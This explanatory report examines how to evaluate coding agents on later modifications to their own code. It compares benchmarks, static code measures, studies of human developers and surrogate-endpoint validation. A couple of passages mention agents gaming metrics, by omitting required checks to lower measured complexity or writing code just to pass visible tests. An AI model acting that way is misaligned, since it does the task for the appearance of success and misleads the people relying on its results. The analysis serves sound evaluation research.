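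The second version started a fresh conversation for every request, as BOBA-Bench usually does, and sent the message after each failure in a chain, except at the last request. The share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent on average, and from 66.8 to 73.9 percent for Opus 5.5. The ten models gained between 1 and 22 points, and the interval excluded zero for seven of them. The extra repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 points.

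Telling GPT-5.6 which tests failed helped more than repeating the bare message. It repaired 30 percent of its errors after the bare message and 46 percent when the message included the names of the failing tests. With the bare message alone, it needed about three rounds to repair as many.

These results are good evidence that undetected errors cause later failures, because the evaluator changed only what the agent knew about its earlier work. However, more than half of the errors survived one repair attempt, even with feedback from a checker that had all the hidden tests, which a real team does not have.

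### Why the studies disagree about verified code

The studies disagree only about code that has passed its tests, where CodeThread has a clear drop and the other two have little or none. They differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain | BOBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's early work | Restoring deleted functions | One or two small changes | 4, 9 or 14 requests |
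| Tests the early work had to pass | Tests the project already had | Tests chosen or written for each change | Tests the developers added with each change, and older ones |
| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Eleven, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Attempts from each starting point | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Average difference | −5.5 | +2.7 | about −1 |

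#### Errors that the first tests missed

The tests are probably the most important difference. SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench check early work with tests aimed at that change. CodeThread relies on whatever tests a project already had for the deleted functions, so it can miss more errors.

Patel and colleagues looked for such errors in the 292 cases where only the developers' version led to success. In 262 of them, a language model judge had found differences beyond style between the agent's restored code and the original. In 54 of the 262, the judge traced the failing test to behaviour that the agent had changed. For example, one original function rejected a call with two lists, but the agent's version accepted it and returned a result. The later task did not touch that function, but a test for that rejection failed. In another project, a function should have recorded the time of the latest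 signal from a server. The agent's version returned before recording it, and a later test failed because the date was empty.

Most programmers would call these bugs, not poor structure. They resemble the inherited failures in the other two studies, except that no test had caught them yet. The developers' version won 292 cases and the agent's won 162, a gap of about 5 percentage points over some 2,500 pairs. Without the 54 traced failures, the gap would be roughly 3 points, assuming that the judge was right and that the agents would otherwise have solved those tasks. A 3-point gap is within the range of the BOBA-Bench results and just inside SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task alone. The judge found no such link in 195 other cases, and their causes are unknown.

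#### The restoration task

An agent restoring a deleted function has few design decisions to make, because the function's name, inputs and place in the program are already fixed. The example description in Patel and colleagues' paper, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy, even lists the steps to follow, including the command that joins the results. CodeThread can show whether an agent writes a good function, but it provides little evidence about how well the agent would organize a program.

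The descriptions may also have introduced some of the errors. The Astropy description includes an instruction to raise an error if the two inputs don't fit together, but none of its four steps includes such a check. An agent that follows the text closely could add a check that the original function lacked. Added and removed input checks are among the changes that led to later failures in CodeThread, so some failures that count against the agents may come from the model-written descriptions.

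#### Which cases each study leaves out

CodeThread excludes any restored code that already passes some of the tests for the later problem. These cases would tend to favour the agents, since part of the later work was already done. Patel and colleagues write that their filter keeps a large majority of tasks, but the final comparison on SWE-bench Verified includes only 186 to 233 of the 441 eligible tasks, depending on the model. SWE-Maintain's similar exclusion affected ten tasks and hardly changed the result.

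In the other two studies, keeping only verified code may hide a harmful effect on difficult projects. Only about a third of SWE-Maintain's later tasks started from verified code. In BOBA-Bench, each model failed to produce any usable verified code for 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, even with retries.

Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains after seeing evaluation results. In each, a model had failed a hidden test on its own code but passed it on the developers' code. They concluded that these tests depended on details of the developers' version that the requests never mentioned. This is a sensible reason to drop a test, but code that is hard to extend would produce the same pattern, so removing the chains makes it harder to find a difference between agent and developer code. CodeThread has no such step. If it did, its two-lists case might have been removed.

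#### Older models, single runs and small projects

Newer models may write better code. The models in CodeThread are older than most of those in the other studies, so a general improvement would fit the results. But GPT-5 had no overall drop in CodeThread, while the much newer Opus 5 had a 3.6-point drop in BOBA-Bench. Running the current models on CodeThread would test this explanation. Even if the drop disappeared, it would be unclear whether the models had become better at writing early code or at coping with flawed code later.

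Random variation in single runs explains the odd reversals in CodeThread but not its overall result. Such variation should favour the agent's version about as often as the developers', but the results were not split that evenly.

Project size may matter more. The median project in BOBA-Bench had 424 lines of code at the start of its first chain, and the median in SWE-Maintain had 1,744. An agent can read a whole program of that size before every change, so the program's structure hardly matters. CodeThread uses established projects such as Astropy, and its average drop was larger on SWE-bench Pro (6.7 points), which draws on professional codebases, than on SWE-bench Verified (3.8 points). Good structure is supposed to help mainly when a program is too large for anyone to keep in mind, and the two studies that found little harm barely tested programs of that size.

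All three studies also use the developers' code as the reference, and the later tasks come from the same developers' history. That code suits those tasks in ways that another good design might not, and the models may remember some of it from training. Both advantages would make agent code look worse than it is. The near-equal results in SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench are therefore more convincing.

On balance, undetected errors seem to cause most of the later failures that can be traced to agents' earlier code. Even when that code has been verified, its structure may lower scores on later changes by a few points, at least for some models, and the drop could be larger in big programs.

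### What a low score can mean

A low EvoScore, or a low score of a similar kind, may therefore mean that an agent missed its errors and not that it structured the program badly. The total alone does not distinguish the two. Suppose agents E and F each attempt 100 later tasks, and from reference code either would solve about 80 percent of any group of them:

| | Starting with inherited failures | Starting from verified code | Total |
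|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 12 of 60 solved | 32 of 40 solved | 44 of 100 |
| Agent F | 2 of 10 solved | 42 of 90 solved | 44 of 100 |

The two agents have the same score. Agent E's code is as good a starting point as the reference whenever it is verified, but the agent leaves errors in most cases, so it needs better checks. Agent F rarely leaves a known error, yet its code is hard to extend. The cause could be poor structure or errors that the tests don't cover, and someone would have to read the failed attempts to find out which.

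How much undetected errors affect a score also depends on how much test feedback the agent gets. SlopCodeBench hides its tests, so an error can go unnoticed through every later step. In SWE-CI, the Architect gets the details of every failing test before each round, which is far more help than BOBA-Bench's one-line message. An error in SWE-CI is therefore less likely to last long, but it still lowers EvoScore in every round until the agent fixes it.

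An evaluator can separate the effects of poor design and undetected errors without designing a new benchmark. Besides the overall result, a report could give the share of later tasks that began with inherited failures and the success rates with and without those failures, each alongside the rate for tasks started from reference code. The evaluator could then repeat the runs, telling the agent when a check fails and allowing it one repair attempt. This would show how much of the loss better checking could recover.

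Which of these numbers matters most depends on how someone plans to use the agent. If a company lets an agent work for weeks without review, both its errors and its design will cause problems, so the total is the better guide. If a team tests thoroughly after every change, it will catch many of the errors before anyone builds on them, so the results on verified code are more relevant.

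## Testing whether measures of the code itself can replace the score

Computing scores based on later changes takes a lot of work, and repeating every later task from reference code roughly doubles it. A static code measure is a number computed in seconds from the text of a program, without changing or running it. Researchers often use such numbers as surrogates for maintainability, as Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) note in *Questioning software maintenance metrics*. An evaluator could measure an agent's code after its first task and skip the rest of the chain if static measures predicted how well later changes go, but most of the evidence so far suggests they don't.

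### What the measures count

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. Analysis tools compute it by counting decision points, such as "if" statements and loops, and adding one. A function that goes through a file and prints every line has one loop and a complexity of 2. If it also skips empty lines, its complexity is 3. Cognitive complexity is a similar count that gives extra points to decisions nested inside others.

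The Maintainability Index combines several measures into one number, and higher values are supposed to mean more maintainable code. A widely used version is:

index = 171 − 5.2 × ln(V) − 0.23 × C − 16.2 × ln(L)

C is the cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, and V is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators (such as plus signs) and operands (the values they act on). The index depends heavily on size. Doubling both L and V lowers it by about 15 points, as much as adding 64 to C.

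Orlanski and colleagues chose narrower measures for SlopCodeBench, because complexity can pile up in a few functions without the program growing much, and a program can fill up with redundant code without any function becoming complex. They call the first problem structural erosion and measure it in two steps:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

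Suppose the code search tool has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Search a file | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| Print a match | 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Only the search function is above 10, so erosion is 96/120, or 0.80. If a programmer splits the search function into two, with complexities of 7 and 6, no function is above 10 and erosion falls to 0, although the program does exactly what it did before and may be only slightly easier to read. Jumps like this matter less in a program with many functions. Orlanski and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 8 and 12 and other ways of counting size, and their conclusions stayed the same.

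Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. If a 200-line program has 50 lines that match a pattern and 40 duplicated lines, including 10 lines that do both, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.40.

None of these numbers depends on whether the program works. A program that never checks its input has fewer branches than one that handles every error, so an agent can lower the program's measured complexity by leaving out something the task required.

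### Agent code and human code

By these measures, agents' programs get worse as they grow. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the SlopCodeBench runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function with a complexity of 13. By the eighth step, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, partly because the agent had given each of seven command-line options its own copy of the same two branches.

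Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these human projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs. The human averages were about the same for hobby projects as for major frameworks, so the gap probably doesn't depend much on which projects they picked. Human code also deteriorates, but less often than the agents' code. Erosion rose over the history of 53 percent of the human projects.

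In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers' on tasks the agents had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models beat the developers on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 scored worse than the developers on the Maintainability Index, so the two measures give opposite results for the same code from 15 of the models.

All 20 models also changed fewer lines than the developers did. Chen and colleagues interpret the developers' extra lines as a deliberate investment in structure. Some of them may be, but the developers' changes also include everything else that happened to a project between the two versions, whether or not a test covered it. The agents only had to make the tests pass and were told to avoid unnecessary changes. Since the comparison stops once a task is solved, it can't show whether code with a low index is harder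 to change afterwards.

### Erosion and success at the next step

SlopCodeBench does allow that test, because each program goes on to another step. Orlanski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.018, practically zero, between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next step. The correlation between erosion and the cost of the next step was 0.167. Line count correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for the cost.

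Even the line count's correlation may come partly from timing, since programs are longer at later steps, which also tend to be harder. Erosion also rises from step to step, so timing should have strengthened its correlation too, which makes a result near zero more surprising. Unfinished programs could hide a real effect because they are often simple. An agent that skipped half the features will have little complexity in its code and will also fail the next tests.

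A better test is to change the quality of the code and see what happens. Orlanski and colleagues did this with two alternative prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, including very large functions, deep nesting and needless error checks. The "plan-first" prompt instructs the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make it correct and then tidy it up.

| Model | Prompt | Strict success | Erosion | Verbosity |
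|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |

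Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for every model, in one case by more than half. Strict success fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. The only increase was outside those six comparisons, where a weaker model, MiniMax M2.7, went from 2.0 to 2.6 percent with the anti-slop prompt, a gain of one step out of 196. The prompts raised the cost per step by about 12 percent on average. In most cases, the code still deteriorated from step to step.

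So an agent can score much better on these measures without getting any better at extending its program, which means they can't replace the score on this benchmark. This doesn't quite prove that cleaner code is no help, because the prompts changed more than the code's structure. Both warn against extra defensive checks, and many of SlopCodeBench's hidden tests cover error handling. An agent that left out too many checks could fail enough of those tests to cancel any gain from better structure. To separate the two effects, someone could have one agent extend the programs written under each prompt, using the standard prompt for all of them.

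### Predictors in the paired comparisons

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain suit this question better because they compare the same later task on two versions of the code. Patel and colleagues ran a logistic regression on 405 of their 454 discordant pairs (pairs in which only one version led to success). The regression estimated how each feature of the code shifted the odds that the developers' version was the successful one, with the other features held constant. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

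| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cyclomatic complexity in the agent's restored code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Extra cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Extra Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Extra statements | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| Extra statements after the later task | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
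| Easier task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |

Changes to input checks and error handling help predict whether the developers' version wins here, but the four static measures of the restored code do not. An odds ratio of 1.83 would raise a 60 percent chance of a win for the developers' version to 73 percent. The agent's function might reject input that the original accepted, or silently use a default value where the original raised an error. A complexity count can't detect these mistakes, because a new check adds one path whether the check is right or wrong.

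A language model identified the changed checks by comparing each function with the original. The labels seem sound, since a human auditor agreed with 48 of 50 on the point that mattered and a second model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. But this comparison requires the developers' code, so it could not replace a score for a program that has no reference version. The number of statements after the later task cannot be used for prediction, because it is known only once the agent has done that task.

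The regression also leaves most of the outcomes unexplained, and its intervals for complexity are wide. The four static measures tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to estimate each one's effect. Restoring deleted functions gave the agents little opportunity to structure a program badly.

In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues asked a similar question about verified code. Out of 336 later tasks that agents solved from the developers' code, they failed 36 when they started from their own. The team tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, each relative to what the developers had done:

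- how many extra lines it changed
- how far it departed from the files the developers changed
- how complex the changed code was
- how many other parts of the program depended on it
- how well it matched the files that usually change together in that project
- how much it overlapped with the functions that the next task would need to change

None of the six properties predicted the 36 failures, but with so few cases, this is weak evidence that the properties don't matter. For complexity, the interval ranges from a ninefold drop in the odds of failure to a fivefold rise.

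Agents also solved 53 tasks only when starting from their own code. One standard deviation more overlap with functions needed later was associated with 2.2 times the odds of such a success, and with 14 percent fewer tokens on tasks solved from both versions. Less complex changes were also associated with more of these successes, the only result that favoured a conventional static measure. Pan and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory, which is fair because they made 24 estimates and about one would look significant by chance.

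The result for overlap makes sense, because an agent that has already worked on the functions the next task involves leaves less for the next agent to do. But no tool could compute overlap from the code alone, because it depends on what the next task is. The same change would have had no overlap if the project had developed in another direction.

### Clean and messy versions of one program

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compares how an agent performs on cleaner and messier versions of code that behaves the same. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, a tool that flags questionable code. They took six real Java and Python projects, had agents either clean up a messy project or make a clean one messier, and ran the tests to check that it still worked. The messier versions had about 4 to 45 times as many flagged problems per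 thousand lines. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 new tasks ten times on each version, or 660 runs in total.

The agent passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 percent on the messier code. A static measure that can differ 45-fold between two programs without visibly affecting success is a poor substitute for a score based on success. However, pass rates this high left little room for improvement, and harder tasks might have produced a gap.

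On the cleaner code, the agent read 7.1 percent fewer tokens, wrote 8.5 percent fewer and went back to files it had already edited 34 percent less often. In the project with the clearest benefit, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers. On one task in that project, the agent used 35 percent fewer input tokens, apparently because it could search for the right helper by name.

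These savings are uncertain. Cleaner code produced a saving on 16 of the 27 tasks designed to show a difference, and a result at least that high would occur by chance 22 percent of the time. On six control tasks, which involved parts of the program that were the same in both versions, the agent read 3.8 percent more tokens in the cleaner project. Some saving is plausible, especially for changes that span several modules, where it reached 10.7 percent, and a score based only on passed tests would miss it.

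Weaker models may depend more on clean code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to tidy up 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions without changing what the programs did. They classed the programs as healthy or unhealthy using CodeHealth, a commercial measure from CodeScene, where two of the team work. Qwen3-Coder-30B broke 19 percent of the healthy programs and 28 percent of the unhealthy ones, and the four other models of similar size showed the same pattern. On a sample of 1,000 programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13 percent of the healthy programs and 16 percent of the unhealthy ones, while Claude Code broke 4 and 5 percent. For both, the difference between healthy and unhealthy programs could be due to chance.

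Unlike Trivedi and Schmitt, Borg and colleagues compared different programs, so the unhealthy ones may have solved harder problems. They also combined CodeHealth with program length and a measure of how surprising the code was to the model, but this predicted which programs would break only slightly better than guessing (0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Studies of human developers

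Programmers have used static measures for decades, so studies of people are another source of evidence. For *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues hired six developers for three to four weeks each to change four Java systems that did the same job but were written by different companies. Software recorded how long each developer spent on each file. The team then checked whether files with "code smells", patterns thought to indicate bad design, took longer.

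After Sjøberg and colleagues adjusted for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 smells was associated with significantly more effort. One smell, in which a component inherits features it doesn't use, was associated with less effort. File size and the number of changes accounted for almost all the variation the analysis explained.

The adjustment may have removed part of the real effect. If tangled code forces a developer to edit a file five times instead of once, the number of changes is one way bad design slows developers down, and holding it constant hides that effect. Adjusting for size has a similar problem, because very large components are themselves a code smell.

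Other research on people is more favourable. Borg and colleagues report that their earlier work linked CodeHealth to the number of defects in a file and to development time. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, found that design-level smells are fairly consistently linked to faults, but that their effect on measured effort is inconsistent once other factors are considered.

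Size is the most reliable predictor in both SlopCodeBench and the Java study, so a static measure that predicts no better than a line count adds little. But an evaluator could not use a line count to judge design. In the code search example, the hard-coded program would score better because it is shorter, even though it is harder to extend.

### Human readers and longer periods

The results for agents leave two good arguments for static measures. One is that people also have to read the code. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds and reread it before every change, but a human reviewer has a much harder time. If the target outcome includes reviewers' time, agents' success on later tasks measures only part of it, and complexity might capture some of the rest. The evidence from people is too mixed to assume that it does, so an evaluator would have to time some reviewers to check.

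The other argument is that the chains are too short. An extra cost of a few percent per change could go unnoticed over three to eight tasks but would matter to a company if it grew with every change for five years. Cuadron and Gupta found no steady growth in their longer chains, but those programs were small. Nobody has shown that the cost grows, and Trivedi and Schmitt leave the question open.

Their method could help answer this question. An evaluator could take the programs that agents leave at the end of long chains, make a cleaner copy of each with the same behaviour, and have the same agents make fifty more changes to both versions. If the agents did increasingly worse on the originals than on the cleaner copies, static measures taken early would be a useful warning of problems that short chains don't reveal.

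## Validating the score against the outcome it stands for

Static code measures have mostly failed to predict success on later changes. Future-modification scores need a similar test, because success on a benchmark's tasks may not go with lower maintenance costs in real projects. An evaluator can carry out this test in five steps:

1. Name the target outcome.
2. Test whether the score is repeatable.
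3. Plant known design flaws and see whether the score falls.
4. Check that the score adds something to ordinary task success.
5. Compare the score with long-run results across many past choices.

The first four steps are fairly cheap. A score that fails one of them isn't worth taking to the fifth, which can take years.

### Naming the target outcome

The score should be validated against an outcome that can be looked up later, such as the developer hours and model fees per accepted change over the two years after first release, for web services that agents maintain and people review. "Maintainability" is too vague for this because it doesn't specify what to measure, over what period, for what kind of software, or who maintains it.

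The evaluator should also name the choice that the score will inform, such as a choice between two agents or two prompts for one agent, because a score that is valid for one choice may not be valid for another. Medicine has the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measures that replace a slower or rarer outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a surrogate as a measure for which a test of whether the treatments differ is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. A measure is therefore a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when a trial compares blood-pressure drugs, but it probably won't when the trial compares cholesterol drugs, which work in another way. Similarly, a future-modification score could correctly rank two prompts that ask for different degrees of modularity but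 misrank two models that differ in how much code they write.

### Testing repeatability

To test repeatability, the evaluator scores each agent on two separate sets of chains, with new early code in each set, and correlates the two sets of scores. This correlation estimates the score's reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between agents. Rerunning only the later tasks on the same saved code would miss the variation in the early work and overestimate reliability.

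A high reliability is easy to get if the agents range from weak to strong, because programming skill alone will put them in the same order twice. If the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the reliability is 15²/(15² + 4²), or 0.93. To isolate the effect of the early code, the evaluator subtracts each agent's results on reference code. The remaining true differences might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. Even if the error stays at 4 points, the reliability falls to 3²/(3² + 4²), or 0.36.

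However sensible the idea behind a score, random error alone keeps its expected correlation with any outcome at or below the square root of its reliability. Here that ceiling is 0.6. Four times as many independent chains would halve the error and raise the ceiling to 0.83.

### Planting known flaws

An evaluator can take 40 sound programs and make a copy of each with one known design flaw that no current test catches. This creates pairs like the two expense trackers, one of which stored only converted amounts. The same worker then makes the same later changes to both versions.

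A third copy of each program can serve as a control. It should be rewritten about as much as the flawed copy, for example by renaming variables and reordering functions, but without adding a flaw. If the score falls as much for this copy as for the flawed one, the worker is having trouble with unfamiliar code, not with the design. The flawed copy's score should also fall only on tasks that the flaw affects. If the flaw is storing only converted amounts, the score should fall when a task changes the exchange rate for old expenses, but not when a task adds monthly reports. A drop on every task would suggest that the flawed copy contains an ordinary bug.

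The flaws must be certain to cause trouble. Otherwise an unchanged score will be ambiguous, as it was when Trivedi and Schmitt found that the pass rate didn't fall on messier code. Discarded information is a safer flaw to start with, because no worker can recover an exchange date that the program never saved. The evaluator can then try milder flaws, such as one rule copied into ten places, to find out how bad a design has to be before the score falls. The effect of a flaw depends on the worker, so the evaluator needs to repeat this step whenever the worker changes.

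### Adding something to ordinary task success

A score can be repeatable and drop when flaws are planted, yet still be redundant. EvoScore ranks models in largely the same order as the share of tasks they solve, so an evaluator could often predict the ranking from that share, which is much easier to measure.

Suppose that, across many agents, a future-modification score correlates with the target outcome at 0.60, snapshot success correlates with it at 0.58, and the two measures correlate with each other at 0.90. Snapshot success alone accounts for 34 percent of the variation in the outcome, and adding the future-modification score raises this to 37 percent. Someone who saw only the 0.60 correlation would think the score had passed a demanding test, although a snapshot evaluation provides nearly all of that predictive power.

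#### Professors and follow-on courses

In one education study, students' later results contained information that their immediate results did not. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in required courses, and all students in a course have the same syllabus and exams. Students must then take follow-on courses in mathematics, science and engineering, again with randomly assigned professors, so weak students can't pick an easy professor or avoid the later courses.

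The main results concern introductory calculus, where the professors mark the exams jointly. Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect on students' calculus results and on the same students' results in follow-on courses. Both effects were real, and a professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised the corresponding results by about 5 percent of a standard deviation. But doing well on one measure did not generally mean doing well on the other. The professor who ranked last on follow-on results was seventh best on calculus results and sixth best in the students' evaluations.

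It is safer to conclude from Carrell and West's data that calculus results were a poor guide to later results than that good calculus results harm later learning. They report a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings, which suggests harm, but this number is probably far too strong. It compares estimates that the statistical model had already adjusted. The model's figures for the underlying effects imply a correlation of about −0.15, and the covariance behind that figure was not statistically significant. The professors' backgrounds support the safer conclusion, since those with more than three years' experience did significantly worse on calculus results and significantly better on follow-on results.

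All the professors saw the calculus exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught more narrowly to it, much as an agent might write code to pass the visible tests. Carrell and West also suggest, in what they call a more cynical explanation, that students with disappointing calculus grades worked harder afterwards to make up for them. If so, the follow-on results made some poor teachers look good, just as a strong agent's repairs can hide poor early code.

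The professor who taught the follow-on course also affected results in that course more than the introductory professor did. The standard deviation of professor effects was 0.136 for follow-on professors and 0.050 for introductory professors. The study could separate the two effects only because the academy had assigned students to both professors at random. Follow-on professors should not be able to affect earlier calculus grades, so Carrell and West tested for that effect as a check and found practically none.

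### Timing human developers

Maintenance records take years to accumulate, but an evaluator can measure part of the target outcome sooner by paying developers to make a change and timing them. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI assistants. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The team preregistered its plan, and 95 percent of the 151 participants across both phases were professional developers.

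The median time for the second change was 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and its 95 percent interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on the AI-assisted code. Code quality, test coverage and how productive the developers felt did not differ significantly either.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 developers in the second phase, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. With 75, they had about a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one. The times were also rough, because nearly half of all participants took breaks and the team mostly replaced those participants' recorded times with their own estimates.

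The trial randomized only who extended which code. In the first phase, the team gave AI assistants to people who already liked using them, and that group included more Java beginners. A difference between the two kinds of code could therefore have come from the people who wrote it, although the Bayesian analysis adjusted for Java skill. The first phase also kept only solutions that passed the acceptance tests, so the trial is closest to the comparisons on verified code in SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench, which found little or no disadvantage for agents' code. The trial took place in late 2024, and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

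To validate a future-modification score, an evaluator could compute it for 50 agent-written codebases, with an agent making the modifications, and then have developers make one further change to each codebase. If the developers were faster on the codebases with higher scores, the score would predict at least the time developers need to make a change. Developers differ a great deal in speed, so each codebase would need several of them, and recruiting enough would be a problem. In the second phase of *Echoes of AI*, a third of the 225 people assigned submitted a valid solution, and most of the codebases that anyone extended had only one developer.

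### When a proxy can replace the outcome

The score must correlate with the target outcome, but correlation is not enough, because the evaluator wants to use the score to choose between agents or prompts. That choice must also affect the outcome in the way its effect on the score suggests. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and most of their results carry over, with the choice of agent as the treatment, the future-modification score as the surrogate, and maintenance cost as the true outcome.

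#### Prentice's criteria

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list four criteria for checking Prentice's definition:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome.

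The last criterion does most of the work. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate, Z for the treatment and f for a probability distribution, it is:

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening. Researchers would like to judge a screening programme by the number of women diagnosed with advanced cancer, since deaths take much longer to count. Screening may change that number, but it must not change the risk of death among women who have had such a diagnosis or among women who haven't. If it does, some of its effect on deaths bypasses the surrogate. For code, the choice of agent may change how many codebases score well, but codebases with the same score must take the same effort to maintain, whichever agent wrote them.

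Nobody can fully verify this from data. A test may find no remaining effect of the treatment only because it was too small. An earlier proposal was to calculate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse and colleagues tried this on two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, using the time until the disease progressed as the surrogate for survival. The result isn't really a proportion, since it can exceed 100 percent. Here it was 134 percent, with an interval from 73 to 195 percent, because the estimated effect on survival changed sign after they adjusted for the surrogate.

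#### Association across trials

Buyse and colleagues instead recommend using many trials and distinguishing two kinds of association. The first is between individuals. In the ovarian cancer data, patients whose disease took longer to progress also lived longer, with a correlation of 0.94 after adjustment for treatment. The second is between trials. The researcher estimates the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true outcome in each trial, then checks how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true outcome. Burzykowski, a co-author, explains in a set of slides that a surrogate is valid at the trial level if this prediction has an R² close to 1, meaning that it accounts for almost all the variation.

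An evaluator choosing an agent needs to know how changes in score relate to changes in maintenance effort across trials, where a "trial" is one past choice, such as replacing one prompt with another. A high correlation across individual codebases does not guarantee one across trials, since codebases with high scores could be easy to maintain only because they belong to easy projects.

Validating the score takes many past choices, not just many codebases. The ovarian cancer data included 1,194 patients but only four trials, too few for the method, so Buyse and colleagues treated the hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units, for a total of 50. If an evaluator has 20 past choices and finds a correlation of 0.5 between changes in score and changes in cost, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 100 choices and the same correlation, it runs from about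 0.34 to 0.63.

#### The surrogate index

Because a single measure rarely captures everything that matters, *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one. It proves that a treatment's average effect on this prediction equals its average effect on the long-term outcome, provided that the short-term outcomes capture the treatment's whole effect on the long-term one. This condition is Prentice's last criterion, which a set of measures is more likely to meet than any one of them alone.

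"The Surrogate Index" applies its index, which predicts a long-term outcome from short-term ones, to a job training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35 percent smaller than with the nine-year data. The estimate is more precise because a prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

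For coding agents, an index could combine the pass rate on later changes, the tokens used per change, the number of regressions and the minutes people spend on review. Somebody would first have to fit it to projects with known maintenance costs. People wrote most of the projects old enough to have such records, and the same number of regressions might mean something different in an agent-written codebase.

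### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still do harm, which is called the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for irregular heart rhythms. People with these rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved the drug because it reduced the rhythms. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

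The same thing could happen with code. Suppose a company has its coding agent write 100 codebases under its old instructions and 100 under new ones. The company gives each codebase a high or low future-modification score and records its maintenance hours over the next year.

| | High score | Average cost | Low score | Average cost | Average cost of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 50 codebases | 100 hours | 50 codebases | 200 hours | 150 hours |
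| New instructions | 70 codebases | 150 hours | 30 codebases | 250 hours | 180 hours |

The new instructions raise the share of high scores from 50 to 70 percent. Under both sets of instructions, codebases with high scores require 100 fewer hours of work than those with low scores. Yet the average rises from 150 to 180 hours per codebase. The new instructions might, for example, make the agent write many small general-purpose components, which other agents extend easily but human reviewers find hard to follow. The better scores save an average of 20 hours per codebase, but the extra reviewing adds 50.

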